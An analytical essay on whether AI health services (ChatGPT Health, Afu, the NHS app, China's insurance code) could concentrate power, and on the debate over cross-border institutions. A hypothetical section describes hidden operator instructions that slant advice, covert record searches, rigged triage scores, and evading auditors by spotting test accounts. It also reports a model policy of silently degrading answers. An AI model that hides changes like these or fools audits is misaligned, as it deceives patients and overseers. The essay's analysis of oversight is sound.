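# AI, influence over whole populations and the concentration of power: the risk and the political institutions that might constrain it

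## What influence over a population means, and who has it now

Hundreds of millions of people now put medical questions to artificial intelligence (AI), and health services have begun to use it to decide which patients go where. People have good reasons to accept this, since an answer comes at once, costs little or nothing, and may save a morning on the telephone. But whoever runs such a service also gains a channel to a large part of a population, detailed records about the people in it and, in some places, a say in who gets treated. Some researchers worry that AI could put power over most people into very few hands and keep it there. Whether this kind of reach could lead to that, and whether political institutions (especially ones that several states share) could prevent it, depends partly on technology and law. It also depends on what we mean by a few words that people tend to use loosely.

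An *operator* is whoever decides how an AI system behaves and who sees its data. An operator may be a company, a ministry or a single person inside either.

### Influence, manipulation, control and power

Influence means changing what people believe or do, by any means from honest advice to outright deception. For example, parents might ask a health app that answers questions in conversation about the measles vaccine. The operator has set the app up to lay out the evidence, recommend the vaccine and state who pays for the service. If some parents who would have skipped the vaccine now take their child to get it, the app has influenced them. Calling this influence does not imply blame, since doctors routinely influence their patients too.

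Now suppose that the maker of one brand of vaccine pays the operator to steer parents towards that brand, and nothing on the screen discloses the payment. This is manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement or by hiding its source or aim. The brand may be good, and the parent might have picked it anyway, but the parent has lost the chance to discount the advice, as most people do when they know they are talking to a salesman.

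Suppose instead that the operator also runs the booking system for the local clinics and refuses appointments to any family that turns the vaccine down. A parent can remain wholly unpersuaded and will probably still comply. The operator now has control, the ability to secure what it wants from people even if they resist. Conditions on access are one means to it; penalties and the removal of alternatives are others. How much control the operator has depends on what else is open to the family. If there is an independent clinic in the next street, the refusal is a nuisance. If there is none within a hundred miles, the operator can demand a good deal more than a vaccination. (Control need not be abuse, either. Plenty of governments require vaccinations before a child starts school, under rules that a court or a parliament can overturn.)

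Power is the broader idea. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs loosen this definition a little, to the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, *including* over the resistance of others. By their definition, an operator that gets its way because everybody trusts its app has power, as does one that bars the clinic door. Weber's word "probability" also makes power a matter of degree and something an actor can hold without using, so an operator that could turn families away already has power over them, even if it has never done so.

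All this assumes that the AI does what its operator wants, which is not always a safe assumption. Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned on 19 November 2026 that AI may soon be able to cut whole communities off from critical infrastructure, "either on its own or in the wrong hands" (The Straits Times, *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*). If an AI system acts on its own, its operator loses power along with everybody else, and the remedy lies largely in how engineers train, test and monitor the system. If the system obeys, making it more reliable gives the operator more power, so good engineering makes the political problem worse. But the operators are people, and others can sue them, vote them out or arrest them. The debate over political institutions is about this second kind of power, which people exercise through AI that obeys them.

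### What would count as extreme concentration

Most power is not an emergency, and Stead and Hobbs try to define the kind that would be. Their definition has three conditions, all of which must hold. AI must help a single actor or a small group acquire power. The actor must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. The result must become entrenched as a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

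An actor might gain power by having better software than anyone else, or better access to the chips and data centres that run it. A lead in software can build up gradually, or appear suddenly if one laboratory's AI begins to improve itself. It can also change hands suddenly if somebody hacks the systems, gives them a hidden loyalty or seizes them by force. Stead and Hobbs add a route that matters more for health care, in which an actor combines AI with an advantage it already had. Their examples include a government that adds AI to its security apparatus, and a developer that makes its AI widely available yet captures almost all of the economic benefit. Power can therefore become concentrated even if everyone has access to AI.

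Disempowerment can be political, as when a leader uses AI for mass surveillance or to overwhelm the checks on his office. It can also be economic, coercive, military or what Stead and Hobbs call epistemic, where an actor shapes what a population knows and believes. A health operator that slanted its answers would be shaping what people know, and one that rationed appointments according to their obedience would be coercing them.

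Entrenchment matters most, because it separates the extreme case from familiar misrule. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and company heads have needed boards and executives, any of whom might turn on them. AI that carries out orders directly would weaken that dependence. Ordinary people have had leverage too, because rulers needed them as workers, customers and soldiers, but automation could erode each of these needs. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could shut out rival countries or companies, and values built into AI systems could outlast the leader who chose them. Lastly, a society might come to depend on the systems, either because it cannot function without them or because the alternatives have disappeared. Of these mechanisms, dependence is the closest to everyday health care, where a clinic that dismisses its receptionists once an app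 has taken over their work will find it hard to go back. Stead and Hobbs present all of these as possible routes and do not estimate how likely each one is.

They also don't settle whose majority counts. Their definition refers to "a majority of people", but elsewhere they describe the extreme risk as global. If the majority must be global, a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove in a country of fifty million would fall outside the definition, which seems odd given the effect on the people living there. A national majority is the more useful measure for the question of influence over a population.

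Ordinary market dominance does not qualify on either reading. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports a January 2026 US survey in which 84% of the people who used AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Google's Gemini. That large lead gives OpenAI some power. But the two figures add up to well over 100%, so many people already use both, and a user who dislikes one set of answers can switch to the other the same day, so nobody has lost the means to resist.

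A public health campaign does not meet the definition either, even if it changes the behaviour of millions. Citizens can refuse the vaccine, newspapers can attack the ministry, and the next government can drop the programme. The company or the ministry would need much more control to meet the definition. For example, the app would have to become the only way to see a doctor, its operator would have to set its own conditions for access, and courts and voters would have to lose the ability to remove that operator.

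### How many people the health services reach

Figures for the size of these services measure exposure, the number of people each service reaches. Only experiments on persuasion can show how much a service influences each person. The figures also count different things (weekly users, registrations, activated codes), so ranking them in a single list would be misleading. It is also useful to know what records each operator holds and whether people go through its service to get care.

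The largest figure for a conversational AI system comes from OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, published on 23 July 2026, reports that more than 300 million people a week bring it health-related questions. That is about 30% more than the 230 million in January, a figure given in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's total at around one billion users worldwide.

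The July launch also let users connect their health records to ChatGPT. These can come from Apple Health, which gathers readings from phones, watches and fitness apps, and from supported US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health. Only adults in the United States, a minority of ChatGPT's users, can do this. The 300 million figure counts people who ask questions, whether or not they have connected any records. OpenAI found in early testing that over 70% of health conversations took place outside the special section it had built for them, so it let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, including one about where to eat.

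By default, ChatGPT asks permission each time before it uses the records, though a user can turn these prompts off permanently. OpenAI promises not to use connected records to train its foundation models or target advertisements, and to delete synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects a source. Data already included in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. These limits are substantial, but OpenAI set them itself. ChatGPT also plays no part in deciding who gets an appointment. In terms of the vaccine example, OpenAI has enormous scope for influence, would have scope for manipulation if it broke these promises, and has very little control.

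The Chinese company Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, also has an AI health assistant called Afu. Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, said on 23 November 2026 that Afu had 150 million users and was the largest AI health app in the world, according to ITHome's *蚂蚁 CEO 韩歆毅：阿福已有 1.5 亿用户成全球最大 AI 健康应用* (2026). Afu is the largest only if ChatGPT does not count as a health app. The 150 million also appears to be a running total since the launch in June 2025. Sing Tao Headline's *螞蟻阿福推出半年月活躍用戶3000萬 七成內地醫生推薦病人用AI健康服務* (2026) gives the company's count of monthly active users in January 2026 as 30 million, a better figure to compare with ChatGPT's 230 million a week in the same month.

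Afu keeps a continuously updated file on each user, combining blood pressure, blood sugar and sleep readings from devices with the test reports and medical records the user uploads. The Business Times reported in *Jack Ma-backed Ant bets on AI health* that the app, then called AQ, also books consultations, sells prescription drugs and takes payment from insurance through Alipay, and that more than 800 million people have linked their basic medical insurance details to Alipay. Ant hopes to reach most of China's 1.4 billion people with its AI health services within three years.

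State platforms are larger still, though much of what they do involves no AI. China's national medical insurance code is a personal digital identity that works across the country. More than 1.3 billion people had activated it by the end of October 2026, according to Legal Daily's *全国医保码激活使用人数突破13亿* (2026). Basic medical insurance covered 1.33 billion people, about 95% of the population, at the end of 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *China's medical insurance covered 1.33 billion people in 2025*), so nearly everyone with insurance has an active code. Patients use it to register at a hospital, see a doctor, have tests, pay and collect medicine, and it brings up records of their contributions, visits, purchases and reimbursements. An AI service built on this platform would be able to reach all of these people from the start.

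India's version covers many people but so far links few records for each. The Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, which the government launched in 2021, gives each person who joins a health account that links records from hospitals, laboratories and insurers with the patient's consent. Prokerala's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission links over 104 crore health records* (2026) cites over 930 million accounts and 1.04 billion linked records, from an official fact sheet of 6 July. That is little more than one record per account on average, far less than anyone would need to know a patient well.

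AI will soon help decide where patients in England go for care. About 41 million people have registered with the National Health Service (NHS) app, and more than 15 million logged in during March 2026, according to Digital Health's *Patients across England can now check appointments via NHS App*. A new AI tool in the app asks patients questions, adapting them to the answers, and either directs the patient to a service (a family doctor, a pharmacy, an emergency department, or advice on self-care) or passes the details to a clinician who sets priorities. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* set out plans to offer the tool to more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and to every app user by April 2028. At the Sussex practice that tried it first, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%. The UK government intends to add a Single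 Patient Record to the app in December 2028.

By the end of that year, one public operator should run the channel, hold the records and help sort patients. NHS England has promised that patients will still be able to contact their practice in the older ways, and that promise matters more for control than any feature of the software.

### Who owns the computing capacity

Conversational AI services run on specialised chips in data centres, and ownership of this hardware is far more concentrated than the services themselves. Türk told his audience in Geneva that five technology companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, which he called a "glaring democratic deficit". His figure appears to come from an estimate by Epoch AI, which names the five as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share was 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.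 Epoch AI converts all chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents using their theoretical peak speeds, and its data do not cover every chip in the world, so the second digit of these percentages is not very reliable.

Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Stead and Hobbs report greater concentration, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlling over two-thirds of capacity. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, because it would leave Meta and Oracle about 4% between them, and Meta's AI laboratory alone seems to have been using around 5%.

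OpenAI and the rival developer Anthropic rent almost all of their computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These companies have real power over a developer because they could cut it off, but renting out chips does not give them a say in what the developer's assistant tells a patient. Google is in a stronger position because it also runs its own assistant, which a great many people consult about their health.

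Reaching a large share of the world's people also doesn't take a large share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (plausibly 1.25 to 2.2 million), and that over the year it split its capacity roughly evenly between research and serving users. If that split still held in December, something like 4% of the world's AI computing capacity was enough to serve around a billion people. China's insurance code reaches even more people, and Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's chips.

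## The case that useful AI can concentrate control and needs cross-border institutions

OpenAI can serve around a billion people with a few per cent of the world's AI chips, and most of those people benefit. The case for cross-border institutions applies even when the AI works well and its operators mean no harm, and it gets stronger as the services improve. People usually make only part of the case at a time, such as in a speech about concentrated power or an essay about patients' rights. The strongest version of the whole case has five premises and a conclusion.

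1. AI services that are worth using give their operators a standing channel to most of a population.
2. An operator can turn the capacities that make such a service useful into means of control, with little change that anyone can see.
3. Operators are few, and users cannot easily leave them.
4. Firms and their systems cross borders while voters and courts do not, and a single government may itself be the abuser.
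5. Institutions that several states share can bind both firms and governments.

On this argument, states should build cross-border institutions before anyone's control becomes entrenched, because a treaty made after that would come too late.

An operator has a standing channel only if most people in one population keep returning to its service over years. China's insurance code already reaches that many people, though much of what it does involves no AI. ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and a global weekly total doesn't show whether they are a majority anywhere. The service must also be good enough that giving it up hurts. United Nations (UN) Secretary-General António Guterres gave a reason why it might be in a July 2026 speech published by the UN. He said that expertise has always been scarce and expensive, and that AI could become "the great equalizer" of the century. People in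 a village fifty miles from the nearest doctor have good reason to open the app and keep using it. However, a channel by itself only exposes people to the operator's influence.

### Five levers in a national health assistant

The argument depends mostly on the claim about hidden change, which is hard to judge without an example. In a hypothetical country of thirty million people, a single national health assistant is free to use and installed on nearly every phone. A foreign company supplies the AI model, and the country's health ministry runs the service. The assistant answers questions, keeps everyone's medical records, decides how urgently each patient needs care, checks that the patient qualifies and books the appointment. It works well, but some officials want to use it for purposes unrelated to health. They have five levers: the advice it gives, the records it keeps, its triage and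 allocation of care, the conditions it sets on access, and its default settings.

An AI assistant can give useful medical advice, such as telling a man with a tight chest at two in the morning to call an ambulance instead of waiting for the surgery to open. Assistants of this kind follow standing instructions that the operator writes and the patient never sees. Suppose an official adds a sentence telling the assistant to talk about smoking and pollen, and not mention a certain smelting works, when people who live near it ask about a cough. Each resident then gets a courteous answer, which is plausible because some of them do smoke. Patients see only their own conversations, so they have nothing to compare the answer with. A local doctor may start to wonder about all the coughs. An outside researcher could expose the manipulation by asking the same question from several addresses, unless the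 operator recognises the test accounts and answers those honestly. This is not yet control, since a resident who suspects the works can still say so, but it helps somebody who wants control because fewer people will think of resisting.

Shared medical records save lives when an unconscious patient arrives at a hospital that has never seen her and the doctor can look up her allergies. *Open-access AI, Global Health and Algorithmic Society* distinguishes a democratic use of health data, which brings earlier diagnosis and better care, from an undemocratic one, in which companies reuse the data without the patient's knowledge. In the imagined country, one line in a table of permissions is enough to let the interior ministry search the records. An officer could then list everybody whom a clinic treated for tear gas or a baton wound on the night of a demonstration. The app would look the same,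 because copying a record leaves the original in place. An access log could expose the search if somebody outside the two ministries read it. Otherwise, the people on the list would find out that the police had their names only when officers came to their doors, and they might never learn how the police got them.

Suppose a ministry that is short of surgeons uses an AI assistant to score patients from 0 to 100 for clinical need, so that the sickest are treated first. An official then adds three points for anyone who lives in a district that votes for the government. A patient with a burst appendix still goes straight to surgery, whatever the district. But thousands of people with bad hips and cataracts have scores within a few points of one another, and three points may change their wait by months. Patients don't know what place they would otherwise have had, and a nurse who confirms the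 scores sees one case at a time. *If AI is to Heal Our Healthcare Systems* (Strange, 2024) argues that the promise of a human "in the loop" has become a loophole that lets governments avoid harder questions. A statistician with the whole list could find the three points by comparing patients of equal need in different districts, but the ministry holds the list. The ministry could also claim that any difference between districts was unintended. Strange warns that a system trained on biased records may steer care away from people in areas of high unemployment and poor housing, even if nobody means it to.

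Every health service sets *conditions on access*. It checks that the patient is entitled to care, and it may require a blood test before renewing a prescription for a drug that can damage the liver. An official can abuse this by adding a condition with no medical purpose, such as having paid all fines or registered for military service. This is control in the full sense, but it is hard to hide. The people the assistant turns away notice at once, as do their families, and any newspaper free to print the story will soon have it. An official can at most disguise the refusal, for instance by having the screen show "awaiting verification".

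Few people open a settings page, so whoever chooses the default settings chooses them for nearly everybody. The ministry can do good with a default that shares records with medical researchers unless a patient objects, because the researchers may then spot a drug's side effects years earlier. Suppose an update later widens the pre-ticked box from "medical research" to "public administration", and the update notice discloses this in its fourth paragraph. A privacy lawyer or a journalist will probably spot the change, and thousands of people will untick the box. The tax office will still get the records of everyone else, more than 29 million people, and the minister can truthfully say that they have not objected.

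Some of these examples support the claim about hidden change better than others. Slanted advice and a quiet search of the records are very hard to see, but they give the officials influence and knowledge. Refusing people care gives the officials far more control, and it is the easiest abuse to see. If there were nothing else to consider, this would weaken the claim, because the change that mattered most would also be the one everybody noticed.

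But the officials hold all five levers at once. They can use the records to pick out the four hundred people who organise strikes, and have the assistant delay their care while it treats everybody else as well as ever. Most of the country then has no complaint, and the assistant can give a soothing answer to anyone who asks about the rumours. So the claim holds if an operator can target a small group and nobody with the power to object can see everything that is happening. In the imagined country, the people best placed to notice are the researcher with test accounts, the statistician and whoever reads the access log. The ministry can block the accounts, and it decides who sees the list and the log.

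The foreign supplier could also slant the advice by altering the model, and this time the ministry might not notice. The example shows only that the changes could be small. We would need historical evidence to know how often anyone has used a real health system in these ways.

### Why leaving, voting and suing might not be enough

Patients who could easily go elsewhere would have little to fear from any of this, even if there were only a handful of suppliers. But having many operators in the world doesn't help a patient much if each runs the only service in its own country. The claim about operators therefore requires that, for most people in one population, the alternatives are bad enough that they would put up with a good deal before leaving.

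Governments can be in the same position as patients. French president Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that countries must be able to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A hospital has even less leverage. Strange asks how much say it can have in the design of a large foreign firm's tool when it is just one of many customers.

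Babylon Health, a British start-up with an AI symptom checker, claimed to cover over 20 million people in 17 countries. In August 2023 it filed for bankruptcy in the United States, entered administration in Britain and began to wind down its services in Rwanda, which disrupted care for about 2.8 million people. The University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026) treats this as a failure of governance more than of technology, because the important decisions were made through company structures and contracts that patients could not see. Babylon ran out of money, so the case is evidence of dependence, not abuse. But its Rwandan patients would have been just as badly placed if the company had wanted something from them. They could not vote out its directors, and the insolvency proceedings took place on other continents.

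A national government can fine a foreign firm, make it open a local office or ban it. The case for cross-border institutions depends on these threats being weak, which they are when losing the service would hurt the country more than losing the country's business would hurt the firm. That is plausible for a small country and a very large company, but much less so for the United States, China or the European Union. Most countries, however, are customers of foreign developers. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, noted in September 2026 that the leading developers are based mainly in China and the United States, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*.

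A government may itself be the abuser, which is a different problem. In the imagined country, the health ministry ran the service and the interior ministry searched the records, so a stronger state would only have made things worse for the strike organisers. Some countries have courts that would stop such abuse, but the argument still holds if, in other countries, the judges, auditors and editors who would have to stop the ministry depend on the government for their jobs or safety.

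The two problems also call for different remedies, even though a single premise covers both. A government dealing with a foreign firm needs allies, and a group of states that bargain together may be enough. Citizens who need protection from their own government need an outside body that can overrule it, and states can agree to bargain jointly with a company without agreeing to let anyone inspect their own ministries.

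### What a shared institution would have to do

To bind both firms and governments, an institution's members must agree in advance to obey its decisions, even when they lose. The institution must also be able to inspect the AI systems. In the imagined country, inspectors from several states might have the right to read the assistant's standing instructions, the table of permissions and the scoring formula without giving notice. They would have a good chance of finding the sentence about coughs, the interior ministry's new line and the extra three points, and the minister could not sack them for it.

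They would then need a way to act on what they found. The member states could suspend the supplier's licence in all their markets on the same day. A big company would take that threat far more seriously than a fine from one small country. Acting against the ministry is harder, because the institution has no police of its own and relies on a government to carry out a ruling against itself. The states where the largest developers are based would also have to join, or at least not stand in the way. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulatory body at the Security Council in September 2026.

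The premise is only that shared institutions *can* do this. People who accept it usually point to the institutions founded after 1945, some of which came to bind their members. One success would show that this is possible, but not that it is likely for AI.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Someone could accept them all and still prefer a more modest remedy, such as keeping a telephone line and a human receptionist for patients who dislike the app. Someone else might fear that a body strong enough to discipline both companies and governments would become the kind of concentration of power it was meant to prevent. The argument needs a sixth premise, that shared institutions would do more good than the alternatives and less harm than the danger they address.

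A sceptic could also object that the argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is made up. The premises are also not really independent (a service good enough to hold a whole population is also hard to leave), so if 80% were right for each, the combined chance would be somewhat higher than 33%. A defender would probably reply that a one-in-three chance is enough to justify precautions, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely, and concentrated control may be harder to undo than the loss of a house.

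### Who makes the case, and where they differ

No one among the best-known advocates sets out all five premises, and they want rather different things.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, focuses on the few people who control AI. In Geneva on 19 November 2026, he said AI is governed "in an almost mediaeval way", with "virtually no checks, no balances, no participation, and no accountability", The Straits Times reported. He added that the technology increasingly controls people's lives, often without their knowledge, which is close to the claim about hidden change. By comparison, he said, a bottle of milk must pass through layers of testing and rules before it reaches a shop. In September he had told the UN Human Rights Council that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI" and that delay benefits only the companies, their owners and their "enablers", according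 to UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*. "Almost unlimited" is an overstatement, since much of the concentration he describes is in the ownership of chips and not in what assistants tell people.

Guterres puts more weight on coordination across borders. Opening the General Assembly's debate on 22 September 2026, he said that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determine the balance of power, and that "this new power is highly-concentrated", as ITWeb reported. He said the danger was "technology without accountability", not technology itself. Six days earlier he had called national action "essential" and global coordination "also indispensable", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

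On 24 November the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", and he named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people trust because somebody held their makers to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports his complaint that most states have had little say in the AI that will shape their futures. National agencies license most drugs, so the medicine example supports accountability better than it supports a cross-border body.

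Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says most clearly of the three that both companies and governments can be the danger. In a January 2026 essay, he listed AI companies themselves as a tier of risk and wrote that they could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The following month he told a podcast that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026). In September a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give the technology up to the government. "To the right combination of governments," he replied. He worried that a government acting alone might abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". He was not sure about handing it over, but he suggested that elected governments together might provide "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance",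 as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports.

Amodei's coalition would include only democracies, while the UN officials want to include every country, even those whose governments are most likely to misuse a health assistant. Democracies might find it easier to agree on rules and follow them, but their coalition would leave out many of the people whose own governments threaten them most. According to The Decoder, Amodei also regards mass surveillance and propaganda as wholly illegitimate when a democracy uses them on its own people, but accepts their use against autocracies. A patient in an autocracy might then have reason to fear both their own government and the democracies.

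They also disagree about what the institution would do. Guterres asks for common baselines, shared methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. That framework might or might not include decisions that governments have to obey. Türk wants independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI, according to Euronews (2026). At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named concentration of power as one of three threats that no country can contain alone. At the same meeting, Amodei listed two major risks, misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Most of these proposals concern the safety of the most advanced models. A rule that kept a model from helping to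 make a biological weapon would not prevent a case like the three extra points on a waiting list.

The sources on health care come closest to the waiting-list example. The University of Cape Town essay argues that a system which sets priorities for treatment encodes the values of whoever built it, and that most patients don't know when an algorithm has shaped their care. Its remedies are to tell patients when this happens, let them challenge decisions before bodies with the power to act, keep public health data under public governance, and open the purchase of AI systems to democratic scrutiny. A national parliament could enact all of these. Strange also asks for more diverse voices in the development of AI and doesn't mention a treaty. These sources give good support for the claim that AI can concentrate control, but little direct support for the claim that cross-border institutions are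 needed.

Most of the advocates also have some stake in the answer. Guterres and Türk work for the UN, the obvious home for a worldwide body. Amodei runs a company that joint oversight would cover. He names firms like his own as a danger, which counts in his favour because executives seldom volunteer that, but offering oversight at some later date commits him to little today. In the fuller transcript in the newsletter Obsolete, he adds that joint governance would be "the work of years", although he has also written that immensely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Asked in February about letting representative governments help write the principles that guide Anthropic's models, he said he would not do it now, because legislatures are so slow. The newsletter's author concludes that Amodei would not accept a fully subordinate position to any government or group of governments under any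 circumstances.

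## The case for national checks and dispersed AI, and the case that the danger is overstated

Two groups of critics reject the case for cross-border institutions, for different reasons. One agrees that a few operators are gaining too much power, but wants rival suppliers, open research and domestic law to keep them in check. It fears that central oversight in the name of safety would itself concentrate power. The other group doubts that AI gives anybody much power over a population, and worries more about patients dying while governments hesitate.

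### Rivals, open research and sturdier institutions

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski accepts that more capable AI could help people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He understands why people who worry about this want to restrict access. But he argues that restricting access lets a handful of private companies decide who may work on the most advanced models, which research they may do, and how much everybody else gets to see.

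His main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade some of a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Researchers objected that the company was altering the model's behaviour without telling users, and Anthropic reversed the policy within the month. Konwinski's complaint is less that Anthropic chose badly than that it assumed the choice was its own. The episode is a real case of hidden change, much like the imagined health ministry's slanted answers about coughs. It also supports Konwinski's faith in open criticism, because the critics won quickly. (They were AI researchers, though, who know what a good answer looks like. Patients are in a weaker position.)

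Konwinski's remedy is a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share enough computing capacity and good enough models to work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would fund it, though he concedes that it would never match the largest companies' budgets. His precedent is the internet, which telecoms and computing companies had every incentive to close but which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it for anyone to build on.

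That precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, since Google and Meta grew into giants using those same open protocols. A commons would also widen access to models without protecting patient records. In the imagined country, the ministry could replace its foreign supplier with an open model that outside researchers could examine, which would be a gain, but the interior ministry could still search the records for people with baton wounds.

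Some dispersal is already happening. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) reports that US models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models, fell from around 70% to closer to 30% in a year. Cheap Chinese models took most of the difference. DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its V4 Flash model, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5. So developers have plenty of alternatives below the very top of the market, but a patient has to use whatever the clinic has installed.

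Governments can cut off access too. In 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on some of Anthropic's models over alleged security concerns, which showed Europeans that they could lose advanced AI overnight, according to Social Europe's *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*. Supporters of cross-border institutions could take this as proof that one government now has power over people who cannot vote it out. Konwinski's allies could reply that nobody should be able to cut off so many people at once, and that an international body would only change who could do it.

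Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on institutions than on open models. They think AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. In their view, AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years ignore this, and so do many of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others understand the obstacles but treat existing institutions as fixed. They point out, for example, that clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. Kapoor and his co-authors would also ask how to make the trials faster.

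They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't rely on keeping AI away from people who might misuse it. They want alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) to be one defence among many, with resilience at the centre. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For a national health assistant, that might mean clinics that can still book patients when the app is down, records that patients can take elsewhere, and an auditor with a separate copy of the waiting list. These measures would directly reduce an operator's control and would also help during an ordinary power cut.

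But somebody has to fund and maintain them, and a ministry that means to abuse the assistant is unlikely to fund its own auditor. Kapoor and his co-authors don't rule out shared institutions. They want both new and reformed institutions, and their slower timetable mostly weakens the claim that states must act before it is too late.

These writers can accept the first two premises of the case for cross-border institutions, that useful services give operators a channel to most of a population and that operators can quietly misuse it. They dispute the third because they think the small number of operators results from decisions that people can still change. They also dispute the sixth, that shared institutions would do more good than the alternatives. The fourth is harder for them to answer, because domestic law is weakest against a foreign supplier or an abusive government.

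People on both sides of this debate could gain financially. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which helps businesses build AI on their own data, and the AI search company Perplexity. Both could profit from cheap, open models, and his essay mentions neither company. The Brussels Times points out that a slowdown binding China would freeze the race while American companies still lead. Amodei called for such a slowdown, and the heads of several rival laboratories endorsed it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, resisted it. These interests are a reason to judge the arguments separately from the people who make them, but they don't make anyone wrong.

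### Why treaties may have to wait for a crisis

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, rejects the fifth premise, that shared institutions can bind firms and governments, at least if states must build those institutions in advance. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025), he agrees that international action would be the best way to prevent many of AI's harms, but he thinks governments won't take it, however well designed the treaty is.

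The main obstacle to an AI treaty is that the great powers have little to gain from one. American companies build most of the leading models, and the United States controls much of the supply of chips. Americans could restrain these companies through state or federal law, without other countries' agreement. If China led the effort instead, the US government would be suspicious of every country that joined, and most countries can't afford to lose American chips and models. Verification is another obstacle, because inspectors might need to see a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and how its developer trained it, which both powers increasingly guard as strategic secrets. Leicht thinks this makes an AI treaty more like disarmament than like an ordinary agreement on technical standards.

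Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States sorted the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips, Leicht expected furious bargaining from countries outside the top tier. India was in the second tier, and the European Union was split between the first and second, yet there was little protest. He concluded that most foreign ministries had no idea what was at stake.

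Governments will also keep changing their minds. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets, and almost failed when senior politicians realised that AI was important and reopened what their officials had agreed. A treaty would take years to negotiate, so this could happen several times. The precedent in cyber security is discouraging. A UN group of experts first met on the subject in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce eleven norms, all voluntary, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* (2026).

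Leicht therefore expects narrow deals that follow a crisis. Britain and the United States agreed to limit their navies in 1922, when the British could no longer afford the race and the Americans had little need for more ships. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme dealt with one danger from one country and included China and Russia, although it did not last. Leicht wants experts to prepare short proposals that leaders could take up separately at "a 2am top-level crisis meeting". Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) also suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis.

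Leicht has mostly been right about the great powers. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*. Days later he announced a voluntary accord with technology companies, whose pledges he called "morally binding". The United States and China did agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is the kind of narrow deal Leicht predicted. Leicht was less accurate about middle powers (countries with some influence but no leading AI developers). In 2025 he wrote that they cared less about AI than the great powers did, yet in September 2026 twenty countries and the EU called for AI to stay under human control, possibly with a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign.

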